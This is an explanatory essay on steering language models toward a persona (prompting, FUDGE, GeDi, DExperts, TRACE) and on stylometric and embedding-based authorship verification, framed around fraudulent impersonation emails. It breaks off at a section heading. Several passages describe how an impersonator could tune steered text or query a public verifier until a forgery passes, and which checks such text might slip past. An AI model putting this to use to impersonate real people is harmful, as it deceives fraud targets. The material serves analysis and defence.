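# Cheap persona steering and the detection of machine impersonation in text

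## What persona steering, impersonation and stylometry are

Persona steering means making a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write like a chosen character or person. A game designer can use it to keep a character's voice consistent. It can also be used for impersonation, which means imitating a particular person to make readers believe that person wrote the text. Parody is not impersonation in this sense, because its readers know it is an imitation. Stylometry is the measurement of writing habits, such as how often a writer uses common words and punctuation marks. Literary scholars use it to work out who wrote anonymous books, and forensic linguists use it on emails and text messages in criminal cases.

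Suppose a clerk in an accounts department receives an email under the manager's name, written in the manager's brisk style, asking for a payment to a supplier before noon. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) gives a fraudulent message in the style of a manager or family member as an example of how an offender could misuse a language model, because a familiar style makes the recipient more likely to believe the request is genuine. The clerk would want to know whether a machine wrote the email, whether the manager wrote it, and whether the manager sent it.

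Different tools address these questions. AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, whoever's name is on it. Authorship verification compares a questioned text with texts known to be the manager's to assess whether the same person wrote both. Neither can establish who sent the message. The clerk would have to phone the manager or use a technical check such as a digital signature to find that out. A watermark, a hidden pattern that a chatbot's provider can build into its output, would help only in determining whether a machine wrote the text.

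Whether a machine wrote a message and whether the message is fraudulent are separate questions, and the answers often differ. A manager who gives a chatbot two lines of instruction, reads the draft and sends it has made a genuine request, although a machine wrote the words. What counts as machine-written is also unclear. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects definitions from the research literature, and one of them covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended". That definition includes an email that the manager typed and then ran through a chatbot to correct the grammar. A detector that flagged the email would be correct under this definition, but the clerk would not learn from it whether the request was fraudulent.

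People also impersonate others in writing without using machines. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) cites the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 and then wrote emails to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. Even a perfect AI-text detector would not have flagged these emails, because a person wrote them. The person who murdered Jenny Nicholl in 2005 texted her family from her phone, so only the wording of the messages, and not a check on the device, could have revealed the impersonation.

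The sender of a message may also not be its composer, as when an assistant writes in the manager's name with the manager's permission. The same problem arises with manuscripts. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, review a long dispute over whether Percy Shelley wrote his wife's novel. One editor of the manuscript credits Percy with at least 4,000 to 5,000 of its 72,000 words, based largely on handwriting. But Mary also copied out works that Percy had composed, such as *Prometheus Unbound*, so a page in her hand does not prove that the words were hers. Suddaby and Ross examined the wording instead and found the novel much closer to Mary's other books than to Percy's. Like handwriting, the account name on an email is evidence of who transmitted the words but doesn't settle who composed them.

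### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary from the text so far. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and a formula named softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

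pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the opening "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The second and third columns below give their numbers. The last column shows the effect of adding 1 to the logit of "your" and leaving the other three unchanged.

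| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Adding 1 to a logit multiplies that word's weight by e, about 2.7, before the formula rescales the weights to sum to one. Here the probability of "your" more than doubles, and the probability of every other word falls. Anyone who can adjust the logits can therefore make chosen words more likely at every step without retraining the model. Classifier-guided decoding does this, using a small classifier to estimate which tokens lead toward the desired kind of text.

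The estimate is hard to make because a voice belongs to a whole message, but the model chooses one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that with 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. So no program can write out every possible ending of the email and check which ones sound like the manager.

The more familiar way to change the probabilities is to change the text that comes before the next token. A prompt such as "write as a strict but friendly headmaster" becomes part of that text and shifts the model's scores for that token. Commercial chatbots also have a system prompt, an instruction that the provider or developer places before the user's words to set the role and tone. Prompting does not change the model's internal parameters.

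### Persona, style and topic

Three properties of a text are easy to confuse. Persona is who seems to be speaking, style is the speaker's habits of wording, and topic is what the text is about. Take this sentence from the manager's email:

"Please pay the overdue invoice before noon, as the supplier is waiting."

- With another persona: "Please pay our overdue invoice before noon, as we are waiting." The supplier now speaks, in nearly the same words.
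- With another style: "Supplier's waiting, can you get that overdue invoice paid by noon? Thx". The manager still speaks and still wants the invoice paid.
- With another topic: "Please book the larger venue before noon, as the caterer is waiting." Speaker and manner stay the same.

A chatbot told to write as a manager can produce a convincing persona who writes the way managers generally do. Impersonating a particular manager to readers who know that manager's emails requires more than a generic style. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that effective mimicry may have to reproduce both the conventions of the kind of text (such as a product review or a payment request) and the individual's habits.

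Similarity in topic can be mistaken for similarity in style. If all the manager's known emails concern invoices, a careless test will rate any email about invoices as similar to them. Gupta and Ishihara guarded against this by asking each model to write about a product category absent from the sample texts. In some of their tests, Zeng and Nini replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels and kept the small grammatical words and the punctuation. This turns both "pay the overdue invoice before noon" and "book the larger venue before noon" into "VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN before NOUN", so any remaining resemblance between texts has little to do with their topic.

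### What stylometry measures

The classic demonstration of stylometry is a study of the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name "Publius". Hamilton and Madison left conflicting lists of who had written which essays, and the authorship of twelve remained in dispute. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used many small words, and concluded that Madison had written all twelve. Hamilton used "upon", for example, about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. Sentence length didn't distinguish them, since TIME reported averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Mosteller told The Harvard Crimson that he ruled out words like "war" and "executive" because their use depends on an essay's subject.

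Linguists call words such as "the", "of" and "upon" function words, because they do grammatical work and carry little meaning alone. Kestemont (2014) explains in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* why these words help identify writers. Everyone who writes in a language has to use them, so any two texts can be compared. They are frequent enough to count, they depend less on topic than nouns do, and writers seem to choose them with little conscious control. Forgers tend to copy rare and striking features first. Starbuck noticed his wife's frequent semicolons and used them when forging her writing, but forensic linguists saw that hers had a different grammatical role.

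The argument that writers have little conscious control over function words has thin support. Kestemont's evidence comes from readers, who overlook the "f" in "of" when they count the f's in a sentence, and he warns that writers may pay function words more attention than readers do. The argument also concerns human forgers. Software that adjusts the probability of every token can change the frequency of "of" as readily as that of a rare adjective, so a steered model may be able to imitate function words even if people find them hard to forge.

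Many analysts also count character n-grams, which are runs of a few consecutive characters. Suddaby and Ross give the example of "The quick brown fox", whose first three-character runs are "the", "he " and "e q". Such runs capture word endings and any punctuation the analyst leaves in. A text also contains more of these runs than words.

These measures have known weaknesses. Rates of function words still vary with genre and topic, according to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), and pronoun rates vary so much that some analysts delete pronouns. Short texts are a harder problem for the clerk because they contain so few examples of each word. In the essays and encyclopedia entries of *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), the most common function word was "the", at 29 occurrences per 1,000 words, or about three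 in a 100-word email. A word used as often as Hamilton used "upon" would appear in fewer than one such email in three. Editing can also hide a writer's habits. TIME closed its report by asking what would follow if Hamilton had written the papers and Madison had later struck out every "upon". Similarly, a chatbot that polishes the manager's genuine email can change it so that it no longer matches the manager's habits.

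### Authorship embeddings and the two error rates

Newer methods measure features learned by a neural network. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network computes from a text. General-purpose embeddings mostly track meaning. In *From Small to Large Language Models*, Jeong and Rockova (2025) revisited the *Federalist Papers*. Scores based on general-purpose embeddings from a GPT model overlapped substantially for Hamilton and Madison, while a simpler statistical method that used only function words separated the two completely.

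An authorship embedding comes from a network trained on texts by many writers. Its developers adjust the network until it gives similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author and dissimilar lists to texts by different authors. Zeng and Nini tested two such networks, LUAR and STAR.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine distance. Each embedding is a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction, so their distance is 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their distance is 1. Multiplying every number in a list by the same positive number doesn't change the distance.

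Gupta and Ishihara measured these distances in Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They used LUAR to compare 2,144 pairs by the same reviewer with 2,144 pairs by different reviewers, and repeated the comparison ten times. The average distance was 0.197 for the same reviewer and 0.371 for different reviewers, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. A questioned review at a distance of 0.22 from the known ones would therefore count as the same author's, and one at 0.31 would not. Distance separates the groups well, since a randomly chosen same-author pair is closer together than a randomly chosen different-author pair about 96% of the time. The groups still overlap because some people's writing varies from day to day and some strangers write alike.

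Because of this overlap, verification will inevitably sometimes accept a stranger's text as the manager's or reject an email that the manager really wrote. A stricter threshold accepts fewer forgeries but rejects more genuine messages. AI-text detection involves the same trade-off. A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of machine texts that it misses. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Geng and Poibeau point out that at 85 per cent accuracy, the remaining 15 per cent may be errors of either kind.

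False positives matter more when machine texts are rare. Geng and Poibeau mention a test in which a detector flagged up to 8 per cent of genuine scientific abstracts. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails written by people and 10 written by machines, and its detector has a false positive rate of 8 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent. The detector will flag nine of the machine emails and 80 of the human ones, so people will have written about nine in ten of the flagged emails.

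### The low-effort and the adaptive impersonator

How often forgeries get through also depends on the forger's method. A low-effort impersonator only prompts a chatbot. Gupta and Ishihara's simpler condition models such a person, whom they expect to be a layperson with little patience for technique. The prompt contains three reviews by the target, about 2,100 words in all, and an instruction to learn the style and write a review of something else. A more elaborate method can still consist only of prompting. In one of Zeng and Nini's conditions, the model drew up three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts and voted again. It voted using its own judgement and received no scores from a verification system.

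An adaptive impersonator tailors its text to pass a known test. The simplest method is to generate many drafts, run the test on each and keep the one that scores best. If 3 drafts in 100 would pass and the drafts are independent, a batch of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one that passes. More capable attackers can use the score to guide the writing, or train a model on the target's texts. These methods all require access to the test or a close copy, which is sometimes easy to get. LUAR, for example, is on a public website for sharing models. An attacker who does not know which test the defender uses is less likely to succeed, since a draft tuned to one measure of style may still fail another.

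A verifier that rejects nearly every prompted forgery may therefore do much worse against someone who can query it. Gupta and Ishihara acknowledge this limit of their experiment and call for trials in which forger and detector improve in turn. They add that a text can fail verification and still fool its recipient. A clerk hurrying to pay an invoice has probably never run a verifier, and a low-effort forgery may be enough for the fraud to succeed.

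## How a small classifier steers a large language model

In classifier-guided decoding, a small classifier estimates the probability that a finished text has a wanted attribute, such as politeness or the manager's voice. A steering program uses these estimates to reweight the language model's next-token probabilities before each random draw.

### The reweighting rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, turns a score for finished texts into a preference among tokens. Call the text so far c, a candidate for the next token v, and the event that the finished text has the attribute s. Then

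p(v | c, s) = p(v | c) × p(s | c, v) / p(s | c).

The left side is the probability of v given that the finished text will have the attribute. The factor p(v | c) is the model's ordinary, or base, probability for v. The factor p(s | c, v) is the expected attribute probability (EAP) of v, which is the probability, averaged over possible continuations, that the finished text will have the attribute if v comes next. The divisor p(s | c) is the same for every candidate, so the program can leave it out, multiply each candidate's base probability by its EAP, and rescale the products to sum to one.

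Suppose the model is about to begin an email and has only three openings to choose from. The manager often starts with phrases like "Quick one".

| Next word | Base probability | EAP | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Hi | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The products add up to 0.20, which is p(s | c), the chance that an unsteered email would sound like the manager. The EAP of "Hi" equals this average, so its probability stays at 0.30. "Dear" has half the average EAP, so its probability halves, and "Quick" has four times the average, so its probability quadruples. A token with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its EAP, so steering cannot introduce a word that the language model could never produce without it.

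With exact EAPs, this procedure produces the same mix of texts as a cruder method, rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the model writes complete emails without steering, and the program keeps each one with a probability equal to its classifier score. At an average score of 0.20, the program throws away four drafts for every one it keeps. If the average score were one in 10,000, it would throw away nearly 10,000 for every one it keeps.

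### Why the exact EAP is out of reach

Written out, the EAP of a token is

EAP(v) = Σ_y p(y | c, v) × p(s | c, v, y),

where y runs over every possible continuation, and there are far too many of these to list. Some enormous sums have shortcuts, but Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain why this one does not. A modern language model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it, so even the probability that a text will end in the word "love" requires a sum over every text with that ending. A neural classifier makes matters worse, because there is no known efficient way to build its score for a whole text out of scores for the parts. The problem is intractable even for a classifier with a single neuron.

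A program can instead sample continuations and average their scores. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, object that sampling is slow and gives unreliable estimates for rare attributes. For instance, if one continuation in 1,000 sounds like the manager, a sample of 100 will contain none about 90 per cent of the time, and the program will then estimate the EAP as zero.

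### Earlier approximations: FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict the attribute of a finished text from its opening. Each training text supplies many examples, one for each opening (its first token, its first two tokens, and so on), all with the label of the whole text. The best prediction for an opening is the average label of the texts that begin that way. This average equals the EAP if the training texts resemble the language model's own output.

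Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on rhyming couplets, where the model had to complete the second line so that it kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. After a first line ending in "fear", FUDGE produced "That's pretty clear", in which "pretty" moves "clear" to the tenth syllable. The language model alone, GPT2-Medium, met all three requirements for none of 154 openings from Shakespeare's sonnets. With FUDGE, it met them for 44 per cent. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 per cent of the time, which Yang and Klein attributed to their automatic checker being too narrow. Because FUDGE has to score each candidate token separately, they considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

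A year earlier, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model that writes in one of two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, depending on a label at the start of the text. Let P₊ be the probability that this model gives to the text so far plus the candidate token under the wanted label, and P₋ the probability under the opposite label. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

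p(s | c, v) = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋).

The small model needs one run under each label to produce these figures for every token in the vocabulary, while an ordinary classifier would need a run per token. The comparison also cancels what the two classes share. "Cinematic" is a likely word in any film review, good or bad, so it gets no advantage when the steered model is writing about something else. Krause and colleagues departed from the exact rule where other formulas worked better. They adjusted the probabilities for the length of the text and raised the result to a power greater than 1 to steer harder.

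Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, worked directly on the logits. They fine-tuned one small language model on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). The steered logits are

z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the large model, the expert and the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. With α = 2, a token three times as likely under the expert gains a factor of nine before rescaling. DExperts makes no separate estimate of how the text will go on. Any lookahead has to come from what the two small models learned in training about which words lead where.

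The method needs little data. In a test on reducing toxic language, Liu and colleagues trained an expert and an anti-expert on about 650 comments each. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and the method lowered toxicity about as much as GeDi did. An impersonator could presumably train the expert on the manager's emails and the anti-expert on emails from the manager's colleagues, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

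### TRACE step by step

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all need a neural network trained for the attribute. TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, replaces that network with a list of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. It also forecasts continuations with a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead of the language model. These two simplifications make the sum over continuations manageable. The language model still supplies the base probabilities.

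**Distilling the HMM.** A hidden Markov model (HMM) is an older and much simpler kind of text generator than a large language model. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. It draws a word using that state's word probabilities, then moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Weng and colleagues used 4,096 states, which with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens makes about 223 million parameters. They had the language model write 10 million texts and fitted the HMM to them. This took about 20 hours on one GPU, and the same HMM can then be used for every attribute.

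**Fitting the weights.** The classifier's score for a text is the product of the weights of its tokens,

p(s | x₁ … xₙ) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ),

with every weight between 0 and 1. The fitting starts from texts that already have scores, for example from human raters or an existing classifier. It minimises the squared difference between the logarithm of the known score and the logarithm of the product. Logarithms make mistakes about low-scoring texts costly. If the product is 0.5, the penalty is 2.6 when the known score is 0.1, but only 0.35 when the known score is 0.9. For each of 76 characters, Weng and colleagues fitted the weights in about three seconds, from some 300 questions and answers.

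**The backward pass.** Before any writing starts, the program works out how well the text is likely to score from each hidden state onward. Let m(z) be the mean weight of the words that state z emits, and let Lₖ(z) be the average product of the weights of the next k words when the HMM is now in state z. Then

L₀(z) = 1 and Lₖ(z) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) × m(z′) × Lₖ₋₁(z′),

where p(z′ | z) is the probability of moving from state z to state z′. The values for k words come directly from the values for k − 1 words, so the program never has to list the continuations. With 4,096 states, each further word costs about 17 million small calculations, which is light work for a GPU. The finished table does not depend on the prompt, and the program can reuse it for every text in the same voice.

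**The forward update.** As the text grows, the program tracks how probable each hidden state is, given the words so far. For a candidate token v the update is

p(z′ | c, v) ∝ p(v | z′) × Σ_z p(z′ | z) × p(z | c).

**Reweighting.** With k words still to come, the EAP of the candidate under the HMM is

EAP(v) = W × w(v) × Σ_z p(z | c, v) × Lₖ(z).

Here W is the product of the weights of the words already written. It is the same for all candidates, so it cancels in the rescaling. The program multiplies each EAP by the language model's base probability, rescales, draws a token and moves to the next position.

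An HMM with two states, "brisk" and "formal", illustrates the lookahead. The next word comes from the same state as the current word with probability 0.8 and from the other state with probability 0.2. Plain words have weight 1 and stiff words such as "kindly" have weight 0.5. The brisk state emits plain words 80 per cent of the time, so its mean weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The formal state emits plain words 20 per cent of the time, so its mean weight is 0.6. The backward pass then gives this table.

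| Words still to come | Brisk state | Formal state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.684 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.468 |

Now suppose the candidates are "Quick" and "Dear", both with weight 1, and two more words will follow. The two states start out equally likely, but the brisk state emits "Quick" nine times as often as the formal state, and the reverse holds for "Dear". After "Quick", the probability of the brisk state is therefore 0.9, and the EAP is 0.9 × 0.684 + 0.1 × 0.468 = 0.66. After "Dear", the EAP is 0.49. If the language model's base probabilities were 0.25 for "Quick" and 0.75 for "Dear", steering would change them to 0.31 and 0.69. Because the two words have the same weight, the whole shift comes from the words that are likely to follow.

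The lookahead is exact for the HMM and the weights, but both are approximations. Weng and colleagues argue from their toxicity tests that the trade-off is worthwhile. The tests took the worst toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged these scores over the prompts. With GPT-2 Large, TRACE scored 0.163, against 0.302 for FUDGE, 0.314 for DExperts and 0.363 for GeDi. However, the figures for the older methods came from earlier papers, and the baselines differ. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.385 in Weng and colleagues' runs and 0.527 in those of Liu and colleagues. Relative to its own baseline, TRACE reduced the score by 58 per cent and DExperts by 40 per cent, a smaller advantage for TRACE than the raw scores suggest.

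### Steering harder, and toward two attributes at once

Steering methods usually have a setting for strength. In TRACE, this setting is a number b. The program converts the EAP to odds (the EAP divided by one minus the EAP), raises the odds to the power b, and converts the result back into a probability. A further constant can shift all the odds up or down. With b = 2, the EAPs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 in the example of the three openings become 0.01, 0.06 and 0.94. "Quick" then has a steered probability of 0.79, compared with 0.40 at normal strength and 0.10 without steering.

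Yang and Klein noted that such a multiplier would be trivial to add to FUDGE but left it out because it departs from Bayes' rule. When Weng and colleagues raised b from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell further, but the text became less fluent, as measured by how improbable it was under another language model. An impersonator would face the same trade-off between a stronger voice and more natural prose.

To combine two attributes, TRACE multiplies their scores for the finished text, which assumes that the attributes are independent once the text is known. Each score is a product of token weights, so the program only has to multiply the two lists of weights token by token and run the backward pass again. Multiplying the two EAPs instead is quicker but can give the wrong probability. For example, if two continuations are equally likely, and one scores 0.9 for the manager's voice and 0.1 for urgency while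 the other scores 0.1 and 0.9, each EAP is 0.5 and their product is 0.25. But each continuation has only a 0.09 chance of having both attributes.

Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large toward text that was both political and nontoxic. The average political score rose from 0.17 to 0.34, and toxicity fell from 0.39 to 0.19. Steering toward both attributes at once changed each score about as much as steering toward that attribute alone.

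### What a list of word weights can and cannot express

A product of weights depends only on which tokens a text contains and how often. It can therefore favor "thanks" over "regards", British over American spelling, or dashes over brackets. It can also change how often a model uses the common words that stylometry relies on. If a model used "upon" as rarely as Madison did and drew each word independently, giving "upon" a weight 18 times that of every other word would raise its frequency to Hamilton's rate. In real text the increase would be uneven, because "upon" is ungrammatical at most positions and has a base probability near zero there.

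The same formula gives "Pay the supplier before the client" and "Pay the client before the supplier" identical scores because they contain the same words. A semicolon likewise has one weight, whether it joins two full sentences or separates items in a list. The language model still produces grammatical sentences, but their order and structure follow its own patterns because the weights contain no information about the target's. The weights also cannot keep a word at a target rate within one text. If "upon" has a high weight, the eleventh "upon" raises the score as much as the first.

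To measure what the simplification loses, Weng and colleagues fitted a neural classifier to the same scores. On toxicity, the error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.386 for the word weights and 0.007 for the neural classifier. On political content, the errors were 0.0064 and 0.0003, respectively. They did not make this comparison for a character's voice.

They ran no stylometric tests either, so any forecast of how TRACE would fare against them is inference from the formula:

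- A test that compares rates of function words and punctuation marks looks at exactly what the weights control, and a steered text could in principle pass it. The impersonator would have to fit the weights to the target's rates. Weights fitted to tell one character from others may mostly pick up names and topics. The sample answer for the character Thor, for instance, brought in Loki and Odin.
- Character n-grams are a mixed case. Runs inside a word follow from the choice of words, but runs that cross a space also depend on which words stand next to each other.
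- Zeng and Nini's masking, which replaces nouns and verbs with part-of-speech labels, would remove much of what the weights change. It would leave the small words, which the weights can adjust, in an order that they cannot.
- An expert who looks at how a writer uses semicolons, as the linguists in the Starbuck case did, could find that a steered text has the right number of them in the wrong places.

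### Better forecasts and richer classifiers

The blindness to word order comes from the weights, not the HMM. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined an HMM with a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads each token and accepts or rejects the finished text. An automaton can enforce a rule about order, such as requiring "however" after every semicolon. The combination is itself a larger HMM, so the program can look ahead as before. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extended the lookahead to nested structures, such as brackets within brackets. Earlier methods could handle these only with computation that grew exponentially with the depth of nesting.

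Both groups had in mind computer formats such as SQL, where every output must obey exact rules. A person's sentence structure follows tendencies that nobody has written down as rules. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) comes closer to handling such tendencies. It treats the language model as the prior in Bayes' rule and combines it with a second model that assigns probabilities to the possible grammatical analyses of a sentence.

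In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues instead kept the neural classifier, which can respond to word order. For each likely next token, their method, SConE, drafts one continuation with a small auxiliary model. It then considers texts close to that draft, treating the word choice at each position as independent of the others so that the average embedding of these texts is easy to compute. SConE estimates their average score from the classifier's score for the draft and the gradient of that score, which describes how it changes with small changes in the embedding. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95 per cent of the outputs had the wanted attribute. However, the estimate depends on the quality of the draft and assumes that the score changes linearly near the draft.

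The HMM's predictions are also weak. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an HMM the opening "they fired the coach after just one", then replaced "coach" with "employee". The HMM's predictions for the next word hardly changed, although "season" should be far more likely in the sentence about the coach. This is partly because an HMM carries information forward from earlier text only through its current state. With 4,096 states, that is at most 12 bits, less than it takes to specify one token from GPT-2's vocabulary.

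Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, identified a further cause. An HMM's prediction is a weighted average of its states' word probabilities, so it can never give a word a higher probability than the single state that most favors that word. Yet the next word is often nearly certain, as after "once upon a". When Zhao and colleagues let a small HMM produce logits instead of averages, it performed about as well as a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a standard collection of news text. The transformer still performed better on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. They attribute the remaining gap to the fixed way HMMs and related models combine information from earlier words.

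Yidou-Weng and colleagues replaced only the part of the HMM that summarises the past. Their method, LTLA, converts the language model's internal representation of the text so far into probabilities for the hidden states. The HMM then forecasts the future as in TRACE, so the stored table from the backward pass remains valid. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 10 to 15 per cent over whole continuations and by 60 per cent for the next token. Steering improved much less, with the score in the GPT-2 toxicity test falling from 0.163 with a plain HMM to 0.152. This suggests that the crude forecast was not TRACE's main limitation for an attribute like toxicity. The word weights may well be cruder than the forecast when the attribute is a voice.

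Two methods from 2026 compute changes to the logits from the context, without the forecast, so they can in principle favour a semicolon in one kind of sentence and not in another. In *CARD* (2026), each user has a short list of numbers that adjusts a compact summary of the model's internal state. A shared matrix converts the result into a change for every token in the vocabulary, and a strength setting scales that change.

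Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, tried to reproduce the effect of training a model on an author's texts without changing its parameters. Their program runs the model over the author's writing and records the error at each word. If the author wrote "Quick" and the model had given it a probability of 0.1, the correction for that word is +0.9, and all other words get small negative corrections. To decide how much each correction should affect the new text, the program runs the model several times on both texts with the same randomly chosen parts switched off. Where the logits for the two texts rise and fall together, it carries the correction over. The resulting changes closely resembled those from real fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.875, where 1 would mean the same direction.

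### Access to the model's probabilities

These methods require more access to the language model than a chat window gives. TRACE needs the model's probabilities at every step and must choose each token itself. It also needs the model's list of tokens and, once, a large number of texts written by the model. FUDGE needs only the 200 most probable tokens. In 2021 Liu and colleagues cut the toxicity score of GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model, from 0.525 to 0.293, although OpenAI's interface gave them only the top 100. LTLA and CARD use the model's internal states, and the method of Zhang and colleagues switches parts of the model off, so these three require a copy of the model or the cooperation of the company that runs it.

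Commercial services have since become more restrictive. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, from the period of o3 and o4-mini, lists as unsupported the option to return token probabilities and logit_bias, a setting that lets a customer add a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the logarithm of a token's weight to its logit has the same effect as multiplying its probability by the weight, so logit_bias amounts to TRACE without the lookahead. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

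These restrictions do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Weng and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B, and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small enough to run on a single GPU. An impersonator who uses a closed commercial model is mostly limited to prompting. The company that runs the model keeps full access to the probabilities, and some watermarking schemes alter them at this same step.

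## Laboratory tests of cheap steering toward characters and authors

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on 76 characters from RoleBench, a collection of questions and answers in the voices of historical and fictional figures. The characters include Abraham Lincoln, the Norse god Thor and Twilight Sparkle, a cartoon pony. Steered generation took about 1.1 times as long as normal generation. Preparation for GPT-2 Large took 20 hours, with 18 spent producing sample texts and two fitting the hidden Markov model. TRACE scored higher than a prompt on a measure called "role quality" for the great majority of the characters.

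### Role quality and circular scoring

Weng and colleagues measured role quality as the average probability that a character's classifier assigns to the generated answers. They chose this measure because no ground truth exists for how well a text plays a role. But the same classifier had steered those answers, so a high score is almost guaranteed.

Let q be the classifier's score for a finished text, and let E stand for the average over the texts that the model writes without steering. Exact steering makes each text more likely in proportion to its score, so the average score after steering is

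E[q²] / E[q].

This is larger than the unsteered average E[q] whenever the scores vary, because E[q²] − E[q]² is their variance. Suppose half the unsteered answers score 0.1 and half score 0.3, for an average of 0.2. Steering makes the second kind three times as common as the first, and the average rises to 0.25. Steering with a classifier that had random weights unrelated to Thor would also raise that classifier's average score. TRACE only approximates exact steering and was compared with a prompted model, so it was not guaranteed to score higher. Still, role quality shows that the steering mechanism worked, and it gives almost no information about whether the answers sound like the character.

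The baseline was also weak. To get its scores, Weng and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large with a short instruction to play the role and no sample answers. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers routinely trained language models to follow instructions. Weng and colleagues defend the short prompt by saying that sample answers would slow down generation.

It is also unclear what the classifiers learned, because Weng and colleagues do not specify which texts they used as negative examples. The positive examples were the 300 or so questions and answers for each character. Fitting the weights also requires texts that do not sound like the character, because with positive examples alone, every weight could stay at 1.

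The printed answers, from the larger model Gemma-2B, suggest that the weights mostly captured names and topics. Asked to define freedom, the steered Thor starts with "Loki, the son of Odin" and then describes "the mighty Norse god of mischief". This reads as an outside narrator describing Thor's family, so in the terms of the earlier email examples, it has Thor's topic without his persona. The steered Lincoln rambles through definitions of freedom of speech. Weng and colleagues also print answers from Gemma-2B with a prompt that included ten sample answers. Two of these are bland, but the prompted Twilight Sparkle mentions "my adventures in Equestria", her home country. This is the only one of the six printed answers that is clearly written in the character's voice.

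RoleBench's answers are also not samples of anyone's real writing. In one, Lincoln looks back on a presidency "marked by personal tragedy and intense political opposition", which reads like a modern encyclopedia. A good score would therefore be little evidence that a model could imitate a living person's emails.

### STYLEMC and scoring by a second measure

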